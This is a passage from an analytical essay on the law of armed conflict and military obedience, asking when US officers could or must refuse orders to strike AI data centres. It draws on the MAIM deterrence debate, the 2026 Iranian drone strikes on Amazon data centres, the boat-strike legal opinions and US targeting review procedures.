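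High rank alone doesn't make an officer guilty of the crime of aggression. At Nuremberg the Allied judges convicted Wilhelm Keitel and Alfred Jodl, who had run Hitler's high command and planned his invasions. But in the later High Command trial, American judges acquitted every defendant of crimes against peace, including field marshals who had commanded troops in the invasion of the Soviet Union. They asked whether each man had been able to shape or influence the policy of going to war. The Rome Statute may be narrower still, since it requires the power to control or direct a state's actions, and an adviser can influence a decision without having that power.

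VanLandingham writes that senior US officers would be criminally liable for wars that violate international law if the United States had joined the International Criminal Court or made aggression a crime under US law. Judging by the High Command acquittals, this is too broad. A head of Indo-Pacific Command who only carried out a strike order would resemble the acquitted field marshals, while one who had pressed for the strike and helped the president plan it would be closer to Jodl.

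In practice, neither is likely to face trial. The United States has no domestic crime of aggression. The International Criminal Court can't try the crime if it was committed by a national of a non-member state or on a non-member's territory, unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States and China are not members, and either can veto a referral. VanLandingham's case for resistance by senior officers therefore relies on professional duty. These officers know more about why a war is starting, and can object while it is still being prepared or retire before the order comes.

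### Were the boat strikes murder?

The rule that soldiers in an illegal war aren't murderers applies only if there is a war. Lawyers disagree about whether the boat strikes, in which US forces have killed suspected drug smugglers at sea, are part of one. Critics in Just Security say that no armed group was fighting the United States, so there was no armed conflict and the dead were criminal suspects. On that view, the killings were murder under American law. The military law scholars Michael Schmitt and Marko Milanovic have also said that those involved may have committed murder, and Maurer has made a similar argument.

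Brian Cox, a former Army lawyer, defended the opposite view in Stars and Stripes in February 2026. Trump has determined, reportedly with OLC's support, that the United States is in an armed conflict with the traffickers. Cox argues that this decision belongs to the president alone and that troops answer only for how they fight, so they must obey orders to take part and can go to jail if they don't. He adds that the constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws would almost certainly prevent a later administration from prosecuting them.

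Cox is right that troops don't have to judge the decision to use force. But he treats the existence of an armed conflict as part of that decision. International lawyers generally treat it as a question of fact about the fighting and the groups involved, which a president can't settle by declaring that a conflict exists. The point about retroactive laws is also weak, because murder was already a crime when the strikes took place. A pilot who obeyed would do better to rely on the superior-orders defence and cite OLC's opinion as evidence that the illegality wasn't obvious.

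This dispute wouldn't arise over a strike on China. When one state bombs another, an armed conflict exists from the first bomb, as OLC accepted in its Venezuela opinion. The crew would be fighting under the law of armed conflict, so the lack of a good reason for the attack wouldn't make them murderers, though they would still be legally responsible for what they hit.

### Should soldiers have a right to refuse?

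In *Reforming Military Obedience*, Ellen Nohle proposes changing the law to let soldiers refuse orders that violate the limits on a government's power to use force. These limits include the international ban on aggression and the constitutional rules about who must approve a war. Soldiers who honestly and reasonably believed that an order broke the limits would have a right, but not a duty, to refuse it, and courts would have to hear their reasons.

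Nohle argues that the present rules effectively extend a president's power beyond the law, because courts rarely stop an illegal war and soldiers who recognize that a war is illegal must still fight. International law has held soldiers responsible for their own crimes since Nuremberg, but has never given them a matching right to avoid doing wrong. American law does excuse conscientious objectors, but only those who oppose all war. Watada didn't qualify because he objected to only one war.

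One objection is that soldiers would end up judging foreign policy. Kollar-Kotelly shared this worry, and thought it would damage the armed forces if members could decide for themselves which orders Congress had authorised. Nohle replies that soldiers would apply public legal rules made by the same elected institutions that are supposed to control the army, and that obeying an order that breaks those rules doesn't serve civilian control. She also expects few refusals, citing research that soldiers fight mainly out of loyalty to their comrades and that people tend to obey even without a legal duty.

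Her reply works best when the relevant facts are public. Anyone can find out whether Congress has voted for an invasion, and a captain who refused to invade Greenland without such a vote wouldn't be making foreign policy. The reply works much less well when legality depends on secret intelligence. To decide whether an attack was imminent, a squadron commander would have to judge a rival government's intentions, which is a central part of foreign policy. Under Nohle's standard, a reasonable but mistaken officer could also refuse an order that was lawful and urgent. A narrower right to refuse, limited to wars that lack a required vote or that the government doesn't claim are in self-defence, would avoid much of this difficulty. But it wouldn't cover most of the hard cases, since a president planning to bomb an AI project would almost certainly claim self-defence.

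### Is a strike on an AI project self-defence?

MAIM's supporters already make that claim. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called MAIM's threat to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive". Dan Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive one, and that its rivals are only trying to preserve a balance of power. They expect states to treat a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their survival, and say that pursuing it could count as an act of war.

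Training a model, however, is not the armed attack that the Charter's self-defence rule requires. Even lawyers who accept force against an imminent attack usually start from US secretary of state Daniel Webster's formula from the 1840s, which required the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some governments now read imminence more loosely and would let a state act at its last real chance to stop an attack, but they still require evidence that one is coming. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly offer evidence that a rival could soon become able to attack, plus the reasonable point that nobody could trust its promises.

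The closest precedent for an attack on AI infrastructure is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, which Israel defended as a way to prevent a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. An attack on an AI data centre would be harder to justify than one on a reactor, because a data centre has many peaceful uses and its owner might never turn the AI model into a weapon.

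Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and they may be right, since international law follows what states do and accept. But a rule that let states attack threatening AI projects would apply to every state. If the United States could bomb a Chinese project because it threatened American survival, China could bomb data centres in Virginia for the same reason, and American companies are currently ahead. MAIM's supporters accept that the threat is mutual, but a government that had to write the rule into law might be less comfortable with it.

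Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence. They doubt that the threat of attack would deter a rival, because a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger of early attacks comes from the race itself, and that MAIM's warnings, inspections and gradual escalation would reduce it. They think that if a rival ignored all of these and fortified its data centres, others would have good evidence of hostile intent. This is their best argument. Such a record would make a self-defence claim more credible, though it would not show that an attack was coming. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

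Under current law, a preventive strike on an AI project would very probably violate the UN Charter. A squadron commander who refused to fly for that reason might well be right about international law, but the judge at the court-martial would probably exclude evidence about the Charter, as Watada's judge excluded expert testimony on the Iraq war, and tell the panel that the order was lawful.

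## Would an order to strike an AI data centre be unlawful?

Because a court-martial would probably refuse to hear arguments about the legality of the war, an officer who refused to bomb a data centre would have to show that the bombing itself broke the law of armed conflict. That argument would usually fail in wartime but would be much stronger in peacetime. A data centre is a civilian building unless an enemy's armed forces use it or are going to use it, and the people who receive the order would seldom know enough about its customers to be sure whether this was so. Lawyers had little except hypothetical cases to work with until March 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon data centres.

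### The attacks on Amazon

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that came down near a third, in Bahrain, also damaged it, though it isn't clear whether Iran was aiming at the data centre. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power, and water damage from fighting the fires (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). About 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region failed or were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and people in the Emirates had trouble using banking and food-delivery apps. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the attack as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

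Amazon divides each region of its cloud into at least three separate zones, so that the others can take over when one fails. At first this mostly kept the disruption local, but in April a second Bahraini zone failed and took the whole region offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Most customers had moved elsewhere by then.

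Iran attacked again after fighting resumed in July. A conflict monitor cited by ICT Business recorded strikes on a data centre at Askar in Bahrain on 18 and 21 July and on another at Zallaq on 24 July. Satellite images support Iran's claim to have damaged both, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Iran described the 21 July attack as retaliation for an American strike on its unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). It also justified the strikes by saying that Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence (Goldman, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, 2026).

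Nobody outside the governments and companies involved knows whether any army was using the buildings. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards attacked in March to find out how the data centres were supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. According to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), Iran also claimed that the US military ran intelligence analysis and war simulations there. The claim has some basis, since Amazon shares in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and its cloud hosts the Maven Smart System, the American military's AI targeting software. But Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that Pentagon rules generally require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official authorises an exception. The article considers it more likely that any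 military use of the Gulf sites involved running AI close to the battlefield, where transmission delays matter, than storing data. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI, judges it "highly unlikely" that Iran knew whether the sites had a military use.

The United States and Israel also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. On 6 April an airstrike hit a computing centre at Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading science university. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that the centre supported the country's AI platform. An economics professor there told the Associated Press that Sharif was "a purely academic institution" (Arab Times, *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts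 Online Systems*, 2026). But Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) relays reports that the attackers may have been targeting AI systems connected with defence research. If those reports are right, the Sharif strike is the closest thing yet to an attack on a rival's AI project, though it happened during a war and hit a university, not a frontier AI company.

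### What makes a building a military objective

The law of armed conflict sorts every object into one of two classes. An object is either a military objective, which an enemy may attack, or a civilian object, which it may not. The definition comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never became parties to that treaty, but every state accepts the definition as binding custom. It has two parts, and an object must meet both:

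- By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A tank is a military objective by nature, but an ordinary data centre has no military character of its own, so its status normally depends on its present use or its "purpose", which here means its intended future use.

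The threshold for present use is fairly low. A data centre that stores intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI clearly contributes to military action. But the contribution has to come from the building being attacked. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon doesn't make every Amazon data centre a lawful target, and an attacker can't declare a rival's whole "AI sector" a military objective and bomb every facility in it.

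According to an analysis in Just Security, a data centre also doesn't become a military target merely because it trained an AI model that the armed forces later deployed. This matters for attacks on AI because developers can copy a finished model to other machines. Once a cluster has trained a targeting system and returned to commercial work, it is a civilian object again, unless there is good reason to expect more military work.

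Claims about an object's future use are easier to abuse. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, published in July 2026, requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put the object to military use, not just that it could. The article's example is a pair of warehouses belonging to Wildberries, a Russian online retailer, which Ukraine struck that month. Ukraine's president said the warehouses supplied components for drones. They were lawful targets if they regularly sent parts to the military, but not if they merely stocked electronics that the army might buy one day. By that reasoning, a large cluster of AI chips isn't a lawful target merely because it could later run military software.

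The second part of the test requires a concrete military advantage. Frightening investors or pressing a government to negotiate doesn't qualify. Backups complicate the question, since an army that keeps its data in four places loses little if one of them is destroyed. UNIDIR and the Just Security analysis agree that backups don't stop the building from being a military objective, but the Just Security analysis adds that they reduce the advantage the attacker can weigh against civilian harm.

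The US Law of War Manual also treats "war-sustaining" objects as targets, the standard example being oil exports that pay for the enemy's war. Most states and scholars reject this because almost any business helps to pay for a war. In a long war, though, an American lawyer could use it to argue that an AI industry with large export revenues was a target even if the enemy's army had never used it. The argument that a data centre was purely commercial might therefore not justify an American officer's refusal to strike it, even though it would justify a European officer's.

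### When the attacker isn't sure

An attacker who doubts whether a building is military must treat it as civilian. The Law of War Manual requires commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Attacking first and finding out afterwards is illegal, so if Iran launched its drones to learn what the data centres did, as it said, the attack was illegal.

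The presumption doesn't require certainty. How much doubt is acceptable depends on how valuable the target is, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how many civilians would suffer if the identification were wrong. A commander might reasonably act on weaker evidence against a suspected missile launcher than against a building that runs a city's hospitals.

For an officer deciding whether to refuse, this presumption conflicts with the inference that military orders are lawful. The commander who chooses the target must presume that the data centre is civilian, but the pilot who receives the order may presume that the order is lawful, and therefore that somebody higher up has already resolved the doubt. As a result, the presumption of civilian status has very little practical force by the time an order reaches the crew.

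### The dispute over shared buildings

Most commercial data centres that do military work also do civilian work, often on the same machines. Lawyers call such places dual-use objects, but the term has no legal effect, and civilian use doesn't protect a building that the enemy's army also uses. A power plant that supplies a command post is a military objective even if nearly all of its electricity goes to homes. But an attacker must judge each building separately, so if an army rents one building on a campus of six, the other five remain civilian.

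An attack on a military objective can still be illegal. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, including verifying the target and choosing weapons, timing and methods that spare civilians where these would achieve the same military result.

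Governments and lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to the civilian parts of a shared building. The United States and Israel treat the whole of an indivisible building as a military objective, so damage to the civilian parts doesn't count as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many lawyers think the attacker must count that damage. Suppose the enemy's army uses one in twenty of a data centre's servers. On the American view, the attacker doesn't have to count the loss of the other servers as civilian harm. The Red Cross view requires the attacker to weigh that loss against the military advantage of destroying the army's servers, and to look for a feasible way to spare the others, such as a cyberattack that disables only the army's machines.

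The disagreement covers less than people sometimes suppose, because both sides count most harm to people.

| Expected harm | US and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians killed or injured inside | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to civilian buildings nearby | Counts | Counts |
| Destruction of civilian customers' servers in the same building | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Loss of those customers' data | Doesn't count | Disputed, because lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object" |
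| Patients who die because hospital systems fail | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| People unable to use their bank accounts for a week | Doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm | Doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm |

Harm to patients is harder to foresee than the table suggests. Cloud companies don't publish which customers use which building, and their software moves work between sites, so the attacker may not know that a hospital depends on the target.

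Moffet and Travers take a stricter position than either of these. They think Iran's attacks were probably war crimes, and that bombing a shared data centre risks being indiscriminate even if an army uses it, because a bomb can't hit only the military servers. They rely on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. By their account, a cyberattack on a whole data centre breaches the manual's rules if the attacker could have targeted only the military machines. They go too far in concluding that international law generally prohibits attacks on data centres, because the manual's example is a case where a more precise method was available. Where there isn't one, a strike's lawfulness usually depends on whether the civilian harm would be excessive, and sometimes it wouldn't be. Their warning about hospitals, water systems and transport is much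 stronger, since such harm could make a strike disproportionate on any view.

The defender must also do what it feasibly can to keep military systems away from civilian ones, as South Korea does by running a separate data centre for its defence ministry. If a defender fails to do this, the attacker must still follow the rules on proportionality and precautions.

### First order: a data centre that runs targeting software in wartime

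Suppose the United States and China are already at war. A squadron commander receives an order to bomb a commercial data centre outside a Chinese city. The Chinese army runs its targeting software there, the way the Pentagon runs Maven on Amazon's cloud. Online shops and a hospital network use the same building.

The building's present use makes it a military objective. If the software is directing missiles at American ships, interrupting it for even a few days would offer a definite military advantage. Recent intercepts showing the software in use would remove most of the doubt. The attack might kill some of the thirty technicians on the night shift and disrupt the hospitals, but few lawyers would call that excessive if the alternative was losing a ship with hundreds of people aboard. Precautions would probably mean attacking at night, or using a cyberattack instead if it would reliably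 have the same effect.

The commander has no legal ground to refuse. A judge would almost certainly find the order lawful under both the Red Cross and American views, and the commander would likely be convicted under Article 90 for refusing.

Different facts could change that answer. Cloud software can move to another building in minutes, so last month's intelligence may describe a building that the army has since left. If the commander knew that the army had gone and wasn't coming back, the target would be civilian again, and the commander would have to refuse. The duty to refuse is less clear when the problem is timing. An order to attack at noon, with two hundred people inside, might breach the duty to take precautions if a midnight attack would work equally well. But the planners may have reasons that the commander doesn't know, so refusing on that ground would carry considerable risk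 for the commander.

### Second order: a commercial cluster in peacetime

Suppose there is no war, and a Chinese company is training a model on 100,000 chips. American intelligence agencies believe the model will be superintelligent within weeks, but they have found no military customers. The president orders a missile strike on the data centre. The military-objective test applies to this attack too, because the first missile would start an armed conflict.

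The cluster isn't in military use, so the American government would have to rely on its purpose. Its lawyers could argue that China encourages companies to share technology with the army, that a superintelligent model would have enormous military value, and that Beijing would be foolish not to take it. Even if all of this is true, it shows only that China could use the model militarily and has reason to, while the standard set out in Just Security requires evidence that the enemy will use this particular object for military ends. A signed agreement to hand the model to the army would be strong evidence, as would messages in which Chinese commanders planned to use it against American missile defences.

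The government would have an even weaker case if it relied on the other fear behind MAIM, that a rival will lose control of its superintelligence. Such an accident wouldn't contribute to China's military action, however many people it endangered, and the test has no exception for dangerous civilian technology. A government that bombed the cluster only to prevent an accident would therefore be attacking a civilian object.

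The military advantage is doubtful too. If the company kept a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere, the strike might delay training by only a few months. That delay could be a definite advantage if the model was about to go into military service. If nobody knows what the model will do or who will use it, the advantage looks speculative. On the Red Cross view, the attacker would also have to count the losses of every other customer in the building and consider sabotage or a cyberattack first.

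An officer's duty to refuse depends heavily on what the officer knows. The crew of a submarine or a bomber would probably hear that the target was a Chinese military AI facility. They would have no specific reason to disbelieve it, and could refuse only at their own risk. A combatant commander or senior planner might have read the intelligence. If it contained some real evidence of military plans, the legality of the strike would be debatable, and the High Command ruling and the superior-orders defence would both protect an officer who obeyed. If it contained only fears about what the model might become, an officer who understood this would know that the target was civilian, and would have to refuse.

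Government lawyers would certainly dispute that last step. They might argue that superintelligence is inherently a weapon, so a building that produces it is like a munitions factory. No court has considered this argument, and an official opinion adopting it would help anyone who obeyed the order. But the argument isn't a convincing reading of current law, because a general-purpose model can write software and design medicines as well as plan attacks, and most of the companies building such models sell them to the public.

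### Third order: a power station that also supplies a city

An attacker might strike a data centre's power supply instead. In the war from the first case, the order might be to destroy the power station that supplies both the targeting centre and two million people.

If the army uses the data centre and the data centre needs the station, the station contributes to military action and is a military objective, however much of its output goes to civilians. If the data centre were the commercial cluster in the second order, which has no military customers, the station would be civilian too, unless it also served a military user.

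Proportionality is a much more serious obstacle here. An attacker has to count deaths that foreseeably follow when hospitals, water purification and sewage treatment lose power, and weigh this large civilian harm against a military advantage that may be small. Amazon says that its data centres have redundant power supplies, so a Chinese data centre with similar equipment might keep the targeting software running, with a brief interruption or none, while the city around it lost power.

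The duty to take precautions might decide whether the strike is lawful, since hitting a smaller target could have the same effect. METIS, an event tracker that doesn't verify its reports, recorded that Iran's missiles hit both the Askar data centre and the substation supplying it on 21 July. Destroying a substation that serves only the data centre would cut off the military user without cutting power to the city. An attacker who had that option and bombed the power station anyway would probably break the law. If the power station were nuclear, the attacker would also have to take particular care to avoid releasing radiation.

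Refusing this order would still be a personal risk, but the officer would have a better case than for refusing the first. The law has no formula for weighing patients' lives against the loss of a targeting system, and a judge would be reluctant to accept a captain's estimate over a commander's. The officer's best evidence would be a planning document showing that the data centre had its own generators, or that the planners had rejected the substation for no good reason. The officer would have to refuse if the order's stated aim was to make the city suffer, or if it treated power stations as targets for retaliation without any military link, as President Trump's threats against Iran in 2026 appeared to do.

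### Facts that would make the illegality obvious

Few orders to strike a data centre would be patently unlawful. In the textbook cases, such as orders to kill surrendered prisoners or shipwrecked sailors, the person who is supposed to refuse can see the crime. A data centre used to aim missiles looks the same from the air as one that stores personal photographs, so ordinary sense isn't much help to a pilot who has only the coordinates.

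Certain facts would nevertheless make the illegality plain to almost anyone who knew them:

- The briefing admits that nobody knows who uses the building, and that one aim of the strike is to find out.
- The building serves only civilians, such as a hospital network, and the recipient knows it.
- The aim is to kill the company's researchers, for example by attacking when most of them are at their desks.
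- The order calls for a second strike on the firefighters and medics who respond to the first.
- The stated purpose is to terrorise or punish the population.

An attacker might regard researchers as more valuable than the chips, but civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Hickey and colleagues set out the Red Cross's three conditions for direct participation: the act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, cause that harm directly, and be designed to help one side in the conflict against the other. An engineer refining a target-selection model during a war might arguably meet these conditions, but one training a commercial model in peacetime doesn't, so an order to kill that person would be an order to commit murder.

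Calling a strike retaliation wouldn't quite make it patently unlawful under American doctrine, because the United States doesn't accept that customary international law bans every reprisal against civilian objects. But the victim state must first demand that the violations stop, warn the enemy and exhaust other remedies. It must also keep its response proportionate, obtain approval at a very senior level, and direct the reprisal at the state that broke the law. Iran's attack on a data centre in Bahrain couldn't meet that last condition as a reprisal for an American strike on Darkhovin.

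The claim that few such orders would be patently unlawful is therefore right for the crews, but much less reliable for the officers who choose the targets. Those officers can't plead superior orders if they know that the target is civilian. Planners compile a file on each site, called a target folder, which should show what evidence of military use exists. Perhaps a few dozen people would read it closely, and they are the officers most likely to have a duty to refuse. To everyone below them, the order would usually look lawful if a single line in the folder stated that the enemy's army uses the building.

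## Who checks a strike plan for legality before the order is given?

Lawyers normally review an American strike in two places before anyone carries it out. In Washington, they consider whether the president may use force at all. At the combatant command, judge advocates read the target folder and consider what the force will hit. They can get a plan changed but can't forbid an attack, because they only advise and the decision belongs to the commander, the secretary or the president.

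In Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight*, two former government lawyers describe the usual process in Washington. The president asks the combatant command for a concept of operations, which sets out the mission, its objective and the forces it needs. The National Security Council's legal adviser then brings together senior lawyers from the Pentagon, the office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the State and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies. They ask whether the United States has a valid claim of self-defence and whether Congress has to approve. Commands in the field don't decide those questions, so if a president wanted a preventive strike on a Chinese AI project, somebody would have to raise the UN Charter at this meeting. A president can skip the meeting, because it is held only by custom.

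### How a building becomes a target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the process at the command. Commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The process would apply to the data centre in the wartime example, where the Chinese army runs its targeting software alongside online shops and a hospital network.

An analyst nominates the building and opens an electronic target folder on it. Once the folder meets the standards in another of the chairman's instructions (number 3370.01), the building goes on a list of candidate targets.

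The commander can then ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking that the building is what the analyst thinks it is. Vetting is optional, and the publication reserves it for targets that analysts could easily mistake for something else or that may have both military and civilian uses. A shared data centre fits both descriptions. But the agencies' answer doesn't limit the commander's authority to attack. If they reply that they can't tell who rents the servers, the commander has learned how large the risk is and may still order the attack.

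Next, a validation board checks that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Valid targets go on a joint target list, or on a restricted list if an attack must meet certain conditions. Planners also keep a no-strike list of places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and neutral embassies. A data centre that served only hospitals would belong on the no-strike list.

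Specialists then choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, using a method in another of the chairman's instructions (number 3160.01). The method has five levels, and the fifth is an estimate of casualties. Slides from ISMLLW (2018), an international society of military lawyers, give a sample level-five entry for a headquarters in Tripoli. Its figures, "D:250, N:12", presumably mean 250 casualties by day and 12 at night, and the entry allows an attack only at night.

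This method suits a strike on a headquarters better than one on a data centre, because it deals mainly with blast and fragments. Destroying a data centre could cause a hospital 300 kilometres away, well outside any blast radius, to lose its patient records. Joint doctrine tells planners to consider such higher-order effects, but they may not know which hospitals use the data centre.

Finally, somebody has to approve the strike, and the more civilians it may kill, the more senior that person usually has to be. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, Michael Gordon of The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than fifty such strikes and Rumsfeld had approved them all. The rule slows down an eager commander, but it does little when senior leaders want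 the strike themselves. The president would already have ordered a strike on a Chinese data centre, so nobody would need to refer it upwards.

### What the judge advocate can do

Defense Department Directive 2311.01, listed in a July 2020 version in the department's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*, requires the armed forces to comply with the law of armed conflict and commanders to have qualified legal advisers. Joint Publication 1-04, on legal support, involves lawyers throughout planning, from the first intelligence work to the attack itself, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs on Legal Support to Military Operations*. During a strike, a judge advocate normally sits in the operations centre with the commander, the planners and the weapons experts. Dan Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, points out in AlterNet's *Ex-JAG officer reveals how Trump's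 Pentagon officials breached 'red line'* that the commander still decides, whatever the lawyer advises.

Congress has protected this advice by statute. Sections 7037, 8088 and 9037 of Title 10 of the US Code, which cover the Army, Navy and Air Force, bar anyone in the Defense Department from interfering with judge advocates' independent advice to commanders. Section 156 gives the chairman's legal counsel similar protection. Congress strengthened military lawyers' position in response to the Bush administration, which disregarded those who objected to its opinions on torture in the early 2000s.

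These statutes have two large gaps. They prohibit interference with a judge advocate's advice but don't protect the judge advocate from losing the job. They also bind only the Defense Department, so the Justice Department can reject a judge advocate's opinion without violating them.

### Plans made in advance and plans made in a hurry

Nuclear plans need the most thorough advance review, because a president might have only minutes to choose one. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, prepares a set of options, each with its own targets and weapons. The command's lawyers check the options while planners are still working on them. The Pentagon's 2013 nuclear guidance requires every plan to comply with the law of armed conflict and rules out deliberately targeting civilians.

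This clearance is conditional. Lawyers can establish years ahead that a missile base is a military objective and estimate how many people nearby an attack would kill. They can't know whether the United States will be under attack when the order is given, or how much military advantage destroying the base would then bring, and proportionality depends on that advantage. An option that would be lawful as a reply to a nuclear attack could be plainly unlawful if a president ordered it in response to a trade dispute.

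If a president wants something that isn't among the options, planners may have to select targets and weapons within hours. The lawyers then have to work from the intelligence they already have, with little time to ask the agencies that collected it for clarification.

Conventional strikes vary in the same way. Joint doctrine separates deliberate targeting, which goes through all the steps above, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Legal advice can be very hurried in a dynamic strike. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley consulted his command's top lawyer before ordering a second strike on a boat, while two survivors clung to the wreck.

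The government hasn't disclosed whether Indo-Pacific Command keeps target folders on Chinese AI data centres. If Washington held the war game that Jacob Stokes recommends, somebody would probably start compiling some. Analysts would then have months to find out who uses each building, which is a legal advantage over choosing targets in a crisis. But a finished folder also makes a strike easier to order, and its legal review can go out of date because a data centre's customers can change within weeks. A president may be told that lawyers have cleared a target without being told that they did so months earlier.

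### When lawyers disagree

A judge advocate who thinks a plan is unlawful can take the objection to more senior lawyers, up to the Pentagon's general counsel. An opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) normally settles the question within the executive branch. *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a retired military lawyer who said government lawyers would treat such an opinion as "very persuasive, if not mandatory".

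Just Security's *Professional Responsibility and the Boat Strikes* describes the professional duties a military lawyer still has after being overruled. A judge advocate's client is the Army or Navy as a whole, not an individual commander. The lawyer may not help with conduct the lawyer *knows* is criminal, but may ask to withdraw on a *reasonable belief* that it is. The rules don't specify how the two standards fit together, or whether a lawyer can still "know" that an act is criminal after more senior lawyers have concluded otherwise. A subordinate lawyer is generally safe in following a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty, and the Navy requires that answer in writing. The lawyer can also ask to read the opinion that overruled the objection, but nobody has to provide it. If the Army orders its lawyer to continue, the lawyer must do so, but can appeal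 to a higher authority.

The article argues firmly that a lawyer with serious doubts must not keep quiet and should put the advice in writing. James McPherson, a retired admiral and Navy lawyer, goes further in Defense One's *Legal experts fear Trump admin is ignoring JAGs on cartel strikes*. He would offer to draft a message for the commander to send to superiors, recording the concern. Such a record might protect a commander who then refused or asked for changes, but it could hurt one who went ahead.

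### The opinion on the boat strikes

The boat strikes are the best recent example of such a disagreement. According to an NBC News story relayed by Raw Story, Southern Command's senior judge advocate began raising concerns in August 2025, before the first strike. The lawyer, whom Air & Space Forces Magazine identifies as Marine Colonel Paul Meagher, reportedly feared that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and "legally expose" the people who carried them out. Six sources told NBC that OLC overruled the objection, but an unnamed administration official told the Washington Post that no Pentagon lawyer dissented.

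The first strike was on 2 September. Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2025) asked the administration to release OLC's written opinion, which they dated to 5 September. These dates suggest that the officers who planned the first strike couldn't have read the final text. But OLC sometimes gives its advice orally and writes it up afterwards, so it may still have approved the strike beforehand.

The opinion is still secret and is known only through leaks and briefings. The Intercept (2025) reports that OLC treats the drugs on board as lawful targets because they earn money for the cartels. This reasoning closely resembles the "war-sustaining" argument that most states reject. Officials also told The Intercept that OLC meant the opinion to shield everyone in the chain of command from prosecution.

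This puts officers who might want to refuse in a difficult position. Former military lawyers interviewed for *Can military members refuse orders?* (Boccia, 2025) said that by the time an order arrives, a lawyer has probably already judged it lawful. In November 2025, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked his legal adviser, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, how a commander should tell whether an order is lawful. Widmar advised that only OLC can determine whether a president's order is legal, according to *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire* (Bertrand and Cohen). He suggested that a commander who concluded an order was unlawful should consider asking to retire, and he didn't mention the duty to disobey.

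Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, has written that once the department's legal authority rules an order lawful, disobeying it becomes a crime. That slightly overstates the law, because a court-martial judge could disagree with the Office of Legal Counsel. But few officers would risk prison in the hope that a judge would.

Many of them can't check OLC's reasoning either. Civil liberties groups sued for the opinion, and on 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer found that the Pentagon had treated it as its effective law on the boat strikes, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reports that he noted a commander could "rigorously follow" the opinion without having seen it, if someone had passed on its main conclusions.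 In late November, the government was still claiming that the opinion was a privileged presidential communication, according to Kalmbacher's *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* (2026).

### One interpretation of the law, or several?

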